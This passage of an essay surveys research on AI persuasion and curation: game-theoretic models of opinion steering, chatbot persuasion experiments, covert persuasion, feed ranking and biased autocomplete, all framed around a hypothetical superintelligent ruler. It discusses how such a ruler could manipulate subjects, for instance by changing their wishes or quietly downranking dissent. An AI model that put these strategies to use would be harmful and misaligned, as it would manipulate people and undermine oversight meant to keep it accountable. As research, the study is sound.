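The rivals need to be real opponents. Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine the trial of a confessed terrorist in which the only question is whether the CIA got the confession legally or by torture. Both lawyers would prefer that terrorist organizations not learn the CIA's methods. If they care about this enough, neither reveals anything, although they still disagree about the verdict. Competition can also fail when there are several things to learn. In another example, two senders with identical interests get stuck revealing something of little use, although everyone, including them,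 would be better off if they revealed something else.

The result also assumes that a rival can run any inquiry the ruler can, without using any resources. This assumption would be the hardest to meet under a superintelligent ruler. Human critics could not investigate as well as the ruler, and their follow-up studies might be too crude to separate good policies from bad ones. Another AI might be able to match the ruler's inquiries, but it could share an interest with the ruler, such as keeping quiet about the weaknesses of government by AI. The theory supports having several independent curators instead of one, as long as they are capable and do not want the same things.

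### Keeping opinion near an even split

In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) asks what a ruling elite would do if it could pay to shift public support. The paper leaves open how persuasion works. The elite might use information, schooling or rewards, so reasoning well doesn't protect the public in this model. In each period the elite prefers one of two policies, depending on circumstances, and can enact it if at least half of the public supports it. Large shifts in opinion cost disproportionately more than small ones.

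Suppose that getting its policy is worth 1 to the elite and that moving support by a share x costs 25x². If support stands at 0.35, the elite has to raise it by 0.15 to reach the 0.50 it needs. This costs 0.5625, so the elite does it and stops at exactly 0.50, because more support would add cost without any gain. If support stands at 0.25, reaching 0.50 would cost 1.5625, more than the policy is worth, so the elite leaves opinion alone. The dividing line is 0.30. If the cost falls to 4x², reaching 0.50 is worthwhile from any starting level above zero, and at zero the elite would only break even.

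| Starting support | Cost of reaching 0.50 at 25x² | Cost of reaching 0.50 at 4x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.0625 | 0.01 |
| 0.35 | 0.5625 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 1.5625 (not worth paying) | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 4.00 (not worth paying) | 0.64 |

These calculations assume that the elite ignores the future. An elite that expects to go on ruling has a further reason to keep opinion near the middle, because it may want the opposite policy next year. Suppose it is equally likely to want either policy, and shifting support by x costs 25x². If the public is evenly split, the elite can get either policy next year at no cost, so its position is worth 1. If support is at 0.65, reversing the majority costs 0.5625, and the position is worth about 0.72. At 0.75, a reversal costs more than it gains, so the elite is stuck with the current policy, gets what it wants only half of the time, and has a position worth 0.5.

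Kunievsky proves that a single elite in this model either leaves support where it is or moves it towards 0.50, an even split. The elite takes bigger steps as persuasion gets easier. Lively disagreement and close elections are therefore not good evidence that a public is free of steering, since a country steered this way would have both. They are not evidence of steering either, because people can divide evenly for many other reasons.

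A superintelligent ruler might have less use for this strategy than a human elite. An even split protects a ruler who might later change its mind, and a ruler that could predict what it would want in ten years would need less of that protection. If persuasion took almost no effort, it would hardly matter where opinion stood, because the ruler could move it at any time. The model fits best where steering takes a little effort and the ruler is unsure of its own future aims.

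Two rival elites who alternate in power and always want opposite policies behave differently from a single ruler. An even split in public opinion is dangerous for the elite leaving office, because its rival can tip the balance at almost no cost. Suppose shifting support by a fraction x costs 25x². An elite that likes the current policy and has 65% support may find it worth paying another 0.0625 to reach 70%. Its rival would then have to spend the full value of the policy to overturn it, so it would not try. Kunievsky calls such a position a "semi-lock". Rivalry can therefore produce more agreement than a single ruler would want. But if persuasion becomes cheap enough, neither elite can secure its policy this way, and in long-horizon simulations opinion drifts back to an even split.

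When rivals compete by providing evidence, as in Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, the public ends up knowing the truth. In Kunievsky's model, rivals move opinion directly, and the public may settle on a view unrelated to the truth. Which model is closer to real life depends on whether AI persuasion works mainly by informing people, which experiments can at least partly answer.

### Why steer people who already obey?

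All of these persuaders need something they cannot simply take. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor cannot order or pay the judge to convict, and Kunievsky's elite cannot act without the support of half the public. Kant's bargain instead assumes that the ruler can already count on obedience. Frederick's subjects paid their taxes whatever they thought of them, and a superintelligent ruler might be even surer of obedience. Such a ruler would need some other reason to care what people concluded.

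One reason is that orders work only for things the ruler can specify and check. The ruler can make people pay a tax, but it would have more trouble making them invest, have children, report a neighbour's illness or put thought into their work. People do such things partly because of what they believe, so a ruler that wants them done has a motive to influence beliefs. This motive would weaken as the ruler got better at monitoring people, or if machines did most of the work.

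Obedience also depends partly on opinion. In Guriev and Treisman's model the public overthrows a ruler it thinks incompetent, and even Frederick's army was made up of men who could have changed their minds. A ruler with automated police and soldiers would be much safer. But until it had them, it would rely on human cooperation and so have a strong reason to steer opinion. Any habits of opinion it created then could outlast the need for them.

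I think the most persuasive answer is that the ruler might need approval because of how people had set it up. Its founders might have required a referendum before major changes, or given it the goal of doing what its subjects want. These measures, meant to keep the ruler answerable to people, would give it a reason to steer them. The models then apply almost directly, even if the ruler could crush any opposition. A ruler with the goal of satisfying people's wishes could find out what they wanted and provide it, or change their wishes to something easier to provide. Greater capability would not weaken its reason to steer people, and would make changing their wishes easier.

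A ruler could have this reason without any bad intentions. Kunievsky allows for a benevolent elite that knows which policy would be best for everyone but has to wait until enough people agree, so it tries to persuade them. A ruler might also want people to hold true beliefs for their own sake, for instance about which medicines work, even if it didn't need their consent.

A ruler with none of these reasons could leave discussion alone, and its subjects would have all the freedom of the pen that Kant asked for. But the ruler would need nothing from them, and their conclusions would affect how it governed only if it chose to listen.

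## How far can AI systems change minds by talking to people?

In experiments, about ten minutes of text conversation with an AI moves people's views on a political question by roughly 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100, which is more than champion debaters or professional canvassers manage. Most of the effect is gone within months, though, and an AI that argued covertly during eight weeks of everyday use hardly changed people's views. These results are compatible because people in the first experiments had agreed to discuss politics, while those in the covert study were just using a chatbot.

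### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 adults in the UK to talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. Researchers usually report the effect as the percentage-point difference in average agreement between people who faced a persuasion attempt and people who did not. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

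A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Bigger models were somewhat more persuasive, with a gain of about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, could matter more. Two releases of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

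Hackenburg and colleagues also tried post-training for persuasion. They trained a second model to predict how much each reply would change the participant's view. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the participant saw the one predicted to persuade them most. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of models that anyone can download, and made a small one about as persuasive as an earlier release of GPT-4o. A ruler therefore couldn't count on having the only persuasive AI unless it controlled which models its subjects could run.

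Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, and never more than one point. This is surprising because tailoring looked like one of a superintelligent ruler's main advantages over the propaganda office in Zhanggong. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the participant's own explanation of it, and trained others on details such as age and party as well. A ruler might know far more about its subjects, so the experiment is good evidence that simple targeting adds little, but weak evidence about targeting based on more intimate knowledge.

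The models were most persuasive when they gave many facts. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Models told to provide facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than that plain instruction. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

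Fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the more persuasive release of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since one model told to make information up was no more persuasive than before. A model pushed to produce more claims probably runs out of true ones. A superintelligent ruler would presumably have more true claims to draw on, so it might lose very little persuasive power by being honest.

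When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most effective methods, they estimated a shift of 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

### AI against champion debaters

An AI moving people 10 points means more if skilled humans can't do the same. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments comprising 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers didn't tell these people whether they were typing to a human or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

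The researchers tried to make the human side strong. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions everyone would argue for, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 such conversations at work. Another group had qualified through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

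| Persuaders | Average shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Even the best individual lay persuader or debater was less persuasive than the AI was on average. The researchers estimated a separate effect for each person, and the highest was 9.9 points, while the AI averaged 13.9 in the same experiments. Among people who started out opposed to a position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human.

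In the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness improved so little that the gain could have been chance.

When the AI was held to roughly the coached debaters' speed and length, it tied with them. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The limits also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say rather than from some insight into people that the debaters lacked.

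Length alone may not explain how persuasive an AI's replies are. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) halved the length of an AI's replies to people who believed conspiracy theories and detected no loss of persuasiveness. Removing the facts did make the replies less persuasive.

The models in the previous section differ on whether persuasion informs people or only changes their minds. These conversations seem to do both. People heard many relevant factual claims but were poor at telling which were true. They were about as likely to think their partner had made things up when many of the partner's claims were false as when few were, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones.

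The citizen with the pamphlet against the new tax would probably lose a text debate to existing AI, even if she were a world champion debater. She could have her own AI argue for her. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides use such systems, the companies that build them can favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A ruler that supplied everyone's AI would have the same power over every argument in the country.

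Most of the effect faded over time. In September 2026 the researchers followed up with people who had taken part in the policy experiments five to ten months earlier. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A ruler that wanted the tax to win a referendum would therefore do better to hold the conversations in the week before the vote.

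### Votes, petitions and money

People might not have thought very hard about most of these issues. Voters usually know more about the candidates in a national election, but AI could still move them. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes an experiment by David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues in which people talked with a chatbot that favoured one of the leading candidates. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris in 2024 moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the average effect of the advertisements researchers tested in the two previous presidential elections.

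Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* reports that Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Donald Trump after chatting with an AI bot, while the shifts in Canada and Poland in 2025 were about ten points. One plausible reason for the smaller American shifts is that almost everyone in the United States already knew a lot about Trump by late 2024.

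Comparing AI conversations with advertisements tested in earlier studies is unreliable because the participants differ. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared the two within one experiment, as part of a project with 19,145 people and seven models. The issue was whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower university fees that states charge their own residents. A campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with an AI raised it by 20.3. The conversation took much longer than the video, so this doesn't mean that AI is more persuasive per minute.

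Chen and colleagues also used the 2025 study's instructions to use many facts, and found no benefit overall. The instructions helped some models slightly but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from about 17 points to 13.

Agreement on a survey is of little use to a ruler that wants people to do things it cannot order them to do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked 14,779 people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

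The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Providing facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for getting people to sign, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. A ruler could therefore alter the visible results of a debate, such as petitions and perhaps turnout, by stirring up the people who already agreed with it, without changing anyone's mind.

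AI is also good at persuading people to give money. In the last of the experiments with expert persuaders, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for that charity. They increased the average gift by about 7p, and the AI by about 21p. When the researchers offered people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

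Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, offered people two virtual index funds, one of them strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced correct choices by almost 30 percentage points. It was just as influential when people learned that it came from a bank with an interest in the outcome. This suggests that knowing what a ruler wants may not protect subjects from its persuasion, though people may be more careful with their savings than with a virtual fund.

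People may also argue back less against an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI argued with participants about questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who knew it was an AI saw little point in trying to change its mind, so they argued back less and were persuaded more than those who thought they were talking to a person. Subjects of a superintelligent ruler might see even less point in arguing. Kant wanted the public to argue with its ruler's measures, but people seldom argue with someone they think they can't persuade.

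### Eight weeks of hidden argument

All participants in these experiments had agreed to have a conversation, and the researchers usually paid them for it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and it takes a side without telling them.

Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

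Eight weeks of hidden argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's views are spread. If it were 30 points on a 100-point scale, the hidden argument would have moved people by about 1 point and the open conversation by about 11. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. With 3,160 people split three ways, the hidden argument's effect may be too small to tell from zero.

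This is the best evidence against the fear that a chatbot could slowly change a country's politics without anyone noticing. The experiment lasted two months, and Kalla registered the plan in advance. The openly persuasive conversation worked about as well as those in other studies, so neither stubborn participants nor a policy on which nobody would change their mind explains why the hidden version failed. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

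The reason the hidden argument did so little matters a great deal to a ruler. People may not have brought up economic policy very often, which would have given the chatbot few chances to persuade them. In that case, more chances would have produced more persuasion. Or the secrecy may have been the problem, because an AI cannot fit 37 factual claims about a tax into an answer about somebody's household budget without revealing its aim.

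Timing may also explain some of the difference. The open conversation came after the period of ordinary use, so its effect probably had little time to fade, whereas any effect the hidden chatbot had in the second week had six weeks to fade. But fading alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference, because in the 2025 study more than a third of the effect remained after a month.

### Campaigns that nobody answers

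Political campaigns have had persuasive AI for some time, but it is hard to find an election that it has changed. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the experiments test "easy-mode persuasion". The participants volunteer their attention, whereas a real canvasser has to get people to open the door. They also probably don't hold their views very strongly, and they treat the AI as a trustworthy source.

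Tadepalli's most direct evidence comes from the American midterm elections of November 2026, when a few campaigns had AI chatbots text with voters. Citing CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), Tadepalli reports that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign contacted replied. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

The low reply rate almost explains why AI persuasion has large effects in experiments but not in elections. Suppose a campaign texts a million people, 1.7% of them reply, and each conversation shifts the person's opinion by about 13 points, as conversations with the AI that competed against debaters did. Average opinion among the million then moves by about 0.2 points. If only the people who stay for an hour are persuaded, it moves by less than 0.05 points. Polls would not detect either change, even if the AI were very good at arguing.

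Some of Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, Republicans did about 90% of that spending, and polls in key races then underestimated the Democrats by about four points. But an advertisement is not a conversation, polls go wrong for many reasons, and the Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. Tadepalli also points to covert influence operations run from Russia, China and Iran with the help of ChatGPT. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on the subject reached a real audience, and some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. They therefore provide little evidence about whether the posts would have persuaded people who read them.

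Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, agrees that attention is the bottleneck, because getting it is harder than being persuasive. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter, including the price of reaching people, costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional methods, which is an improvement but not a dramatic one. The estimate comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which treats persuasion as having two steps, because people have to receive a message before they can accept it. AI makes the argument very cheap to produce, but the campaign still has to pay to find people who will listen.

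Tadepalli and Simon write about campaigns, companies and foreign governments that have to compete for attention. Tadepalli explicitly leaves aside an AI that controls a platform and could manipulate its recommendations. A ruler would be much more like that AI than like a candidate sending unwanted texts.

### What a ruler could change

Paying people, as the researchers did, would be the simplest way for a ruler to get their attention. The people whom the debaters and the AI tried to persuade earned about £12 an hour, so a typical 14-minute conversation cost about £2.80 in wages. A government could offer that to 50 million adults for £140 million, a small sum for a state. If about one person in five changed their answer, as happened after Kalla's open conversation, the wages would come to roughly £13 per person persuaded.

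Paying people to listen would leave speech formally free, since nobody would be forced to take part or punished for disagreeing. Some people would refuse, and they might well be those with the firmest views. But small payments can overcome much indifference, as the quiz prizes did among the Beijing students.

A ruler could also make the subject hard to avoid. People need to renew licences, see doctors and ask about their pensions, and if they did these things through the ruler's AI, it could bring up the tax every time. The ruler might even require people to talk to the AI before voting on the tax, and call this civic education. Forcing people to listen interferes with them, but it doesn't forbid any speech.

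Kalla's participants also had the protection of competing sources of information, which a ruler's subjects might not have. During the eight weeks, the participants could still read the news, talk to friends or ask another company's chatbot. There is some evidence that such sources matter. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that AI could argue people into conspiracy beliefs as well as out of them, but that a later correction could reverse the damage. A ruler that ran all the chatbots, or filled the web they learned from with its own material, could prevent such a correction.

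So a ruler could remove much, but not all, of what kept the effect small in Kalla's experiment and in the midterms. If hidden persuasion is weak because it has to be hidden, it would stay weak however often the subject came up. A ruler could increase the amount of persuasion only by giving up some secrecy, because people would notice if every conversation about their pension turned to the tax.

For this reason, a ruler would probably do better to argue openly. That goes against the usual picture of AI manipulation, in which the danger is influence that people can't see. Openness seems to weaken persuasion very little. Costello, Pennycook and Rand told some participants that the AI intended to persuade them, and its effect was not detectably weaker. The bank's chatbot was no less persuasive when people knew of the bank's interest. These were single encounters, though, and people might grow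 suspicious or bored if their government argued with them for years.

Fading would be a problem for the ruler too. It could repeat the conversations, but the experts' contest does not show whether repetition would sustain the effect or build on it. As a rough example, suppose people had one conversation a month, each added 13 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift survived until the next. The total shift would eventually cycle between about 22 points just after each conversation and about 9 just before the next. Nobody has tested this. The tenth conversation about a tax might well change minds less than the first, and forcing people to take part would not by itself make them think about what the ruler tells them.

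A ruler would not always need a large shift, either. Kalla's hidden chatbot produced a gain of one percentage point, which would be enough to win a referendum on the tax if 49.5% of the public already supported it. An effect that small would do little to reverse a large majority, but it could be enough for a ruler that already kept opinion close to an even split, as the elite does in Kunievsky's model.

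### How much better might a superintelligence be?

Researchers have so far measured persuasion only by ordinary language models, in conversations that mostly lasted less than 15 minutes. Applying their results to a superintelligent ruler requires extrapolating well beyond the conditions they tested.

The trend with size suggests gradual improvement. If each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.6 points, a model with a million times as much would gain fewer than 10 points. But the trend is a poor guide to a superintelligence, because it was unreliable even among the models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, and a superintelligence would presumably differ from today's models in more than computing power.

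Writing faster would not help an AI much either, because people have to read what it writes. Six replies of 294 words total nearly 1,800 words, which take more than seven minutes to read at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. A typical conversation in the contest with experts lasted only 14 minutes. If an AI tried to win by producing ten times as many facts, people would stop reading.

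A superintelligent ruler could try to choose better facts. The researchers' second model was trained on about 56,000 conversations and picked the most promising of 12 or 20 replies. A ruler could consider thousands of replies, learn from conversations with an entire population, and see what people did afterwards as well as what they told a survey. It might also know each person well enough to make tailoring worthwhile. A friend of twenty years knows which argument will move you, and a stranger who knew only your age and party usually couldn't guess it. No experiment has tested how persuasive an AI with that kind of knowledge would be, so the weak results for personalization should not reassure us much about a ruler that had it.

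The strongest reason to expect a limit is people's existing knowledge. In the contest with experts, the AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The American election shifts were smaller than the Canadian and Polish ones, and much smaller than those on ordinary policy questions. If this pattern held for a superintelligence, it would have the most trouble changing minds on subjects where people had long experience and settled opinions, such as whether their own town had become a worse place to live. Opinions about a complicated new tax would be among the easiest to change, especially if people had learned nearly everything they knew about it from the ruler.

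## How far do opinions follow what people are shown and helped to write?

In experiments, reordering the posts in people's feeds changes their political views a little, and finishing their sentences for them changes their views much more. Most participants noticed neither influence. Both methods avoid the main obstacle that persuasive chatbots faced, which was getting people to sit through an argument.

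### Legal, public and unseen

If the citizen posts her pamphlet against the tax online, the platform has to choose whom to show it to, because people post far more every day than anyone could read. *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* (Lazar, 2024) describes this choice as two steps. Filtering cuts the pool of posts to a shortlist for each reader, and ranking orders it. Most readers get through only the top of the shortlist. The X users studied in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) saw an average of 158 posts a day, so a pamphlet that always ranked 500th would hardly ever reach them.

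Lazar measures amplification on a scale from zero to one, according to how many shortlists include a post and how high it ranks on them. At one, the post is at the top of everybody's list. Lazar thinks X may have done this for its chief executive's posts after the executive complained of getting too little attention. At zero, the post is on no shortlist and is a "bare post", which people find only if they visit the place where its author put it. Between these extremes, a platform can consider a post for everyone's feed, for the feeds of the author's followers, or for only some of those followers. Reducing the pamphlet's amplification means fewer people read it, even though it hasn't been removed.

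Ranking differs from moderation, which in Lazar's sense means enforcing a platform's rules against someone who has broken them. If a moderator takes down the citizen's pamphlet, she can ask which rule she broke, but a ruler who ranks it 500th hasn't accused her of breaking any.

Lazar points out that a single platform can decide whether a speaker's message reaches a particular audience, but not whether it reaches any audience, since she can always post somewhere else. If a ruler curated every channel, she would lose that option. She could still hand out leaflets in the street, and her speech would be formally free, but she would reach very few people.

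Platforms also recommend accounts to follow and groups to join. These recommendations can matter more than the ranking of any one post, because a reader who accepts one keeps seeing posts from that account or group.

### Switching an algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, users of X could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from other accounts. For *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three-quarters had previously used the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could test the effects of switching the algorithm both on and off.

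| Feed before the study | Feed during the study | Gave priority to Republican issues | Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | Did not view Zelensky positively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

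Switching the algorithm on shifted people's opinions in a conservative direction. They gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime, were more likely to reject the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, and were less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. Across all the questions about policy and current news, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. That is about a third of the shift from one open conversation with an AI in Kalla's experiment, and more than three times the shift from eight weeks of hidden argument.

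Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. A small sample can't explain this, because more people had started on the algorithmic feed (3,759) than on the chronological one (1,206). Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. The people whose opinions changed were mostly Republicans and independents, who were presumably already more open to conservative posts.

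The two feeds differed more in who was posting than in their politics. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, and liberal posts outnumbered them in both. News organizations' share of posts was 11.3% in the algorithmic feed, down from 26.7% in the chronological one, while political activists' share was 27.3%, up from 21.5%.

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasts because of the accounts people start to follow. Users who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, even their chronological feeds, which the algorithm does not arrange, would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so much of what it had led them to remained in their feeds.

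This may explain an earlier result that had reassured many people. During the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, moved Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. The users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. The experiment tested only the effect of leaving an algorithm people had already been using. The same test on X found no detectable change in attitudes either, so the Facebook result doesn't show that the algorithm had no influence when people first started using it.

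The explanation is plausible but not certain. People who use a chronological feed have chosen it over the default, so they may care more about control and react differently to what an algorithm shows them. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other measured traits, but couldn't rule this out. The accounts people follow also can't explain every null result from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. As Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, other Meta experiments changed the content of the feed directly, by removing reshared posts or showing people less from like-minded sources, and also left attitudes unchanged.

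The X experiment doesn't show that the company was steering anyone. Its algorithm seems to have favoured right-wing content as early as 2016, under different owners. It also favoured popular posts, which had on average nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. The shift in opinion may have been a by-product of keeping people engaged. A curator that set out to change opinions might shift them further.

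### Reordering posts on purpose

During the 2024 American campaign, Piccardi and colleagues tested a feed ranking designed to change how people felt. A language model read the posts in 1,256 people's X feeds and flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. For one week, a browser extension moved the flagged posts far down the feed for some participants and added more such posts for others.

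People who saw fewer of these posts ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw more of them ended 2.5 degrees cooler. The researchers estimate that each shift equals about three years' growth in hostility between American parties, but the true size of either effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than four degrees.

The extension added about 11 hostile posts a day for the average person in one group and pushed down about 85 a day in the other, yet the effects were similar in size. A curator that wanted to stir up anger against the tax's opponents might therefore need to change only a small part of what people saw.

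Afterwards, 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. The researchers also detected no change in how much participants used the site or how often they liked and reposted. Curation is easier to conceal than argument because the curator doesn't have to write anything. In this experiment, other users had written every post, and the extension changed only whether and when participants saw it.

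In a longer test, Stray and colleagues gave 9,386 people a browser extension that could change their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months around the same election. Some participants kept their normal feeds, and the rest got one of five rankings meant to improve relations between the parties. One ranking favoured posts that both Republicans and Democrats were likely to value, and another added items from 95 reputable news sources.

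On average, the five rankings reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. The rankings had no detectable effect on support for political violence. They also didn't increase people's knowledge of the news, even when news made up as much as 15% of the feed.

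Six months of reordered feeds in Stray and colleagues' experiment changed people slightly less than one week did in Piccardi's. This is evidence that a small nudge repeated every day need not add up to a large change, though the comparison is rough. The two experiments moved different posts, and Stray and colleagues could alter feeds only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones.

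### Suggestions that appear as people write

Curation affects what the citizen's readers see, and an AI writing assistant could also affect what she writes in her pamphlet. Many email programs and word processors already offer to complete people's sentences, and a person who accepts a suggestion may come to hold the opinion in it.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that argued one side or the other, which affected both what they wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. Jakesch and colleagues called this "latent persuasion" because a model that makes some views easier to express may influence people even if no one has written a message to persuade them.

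*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments involving 2,582 people. In the first, participants wrote a short essay on whether schools should use standardized tests. As they typed, some saw suggestions of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that these participants' opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote alone. On a scale of 0 to 100, that is about 12 points, roughly as much as a conversation with a persuasive AI shifts opinions.

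A third group read a list of the assistant's arguments and then wrote without help. The list had less effect than the suggestions, so the suggestions did more than supply information. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that people were influenced partly by putting the biased views into their own writing.

About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, but their opinions shifted as well. Their own choices put them in this group, so comparing them with everyone who wrote alone is less reliable than comparing the randomly chosen groups. But people who disagreed with the assistant probably refused its suggestions more often, which should have made any shift look smaller.

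The second experiment measured people's opinions some weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who wrote with the assistant shifted towards its position, which was conservative on some topics and liberal on others, while the opinions of those who wrote alone did not shift.

Few participants realized that the assistant had shifted their views. About three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how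 you write*.

This agrees with the finding that a persuasive chatbot stays nearly as persuasive when it reveals its purpose. A law requiring the ruler to label its writing assistant as biased would probably not protect people much. A warning next to each suggestion might work better. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team was wondering about this, but the experiments gave only general warnings before or after the task.

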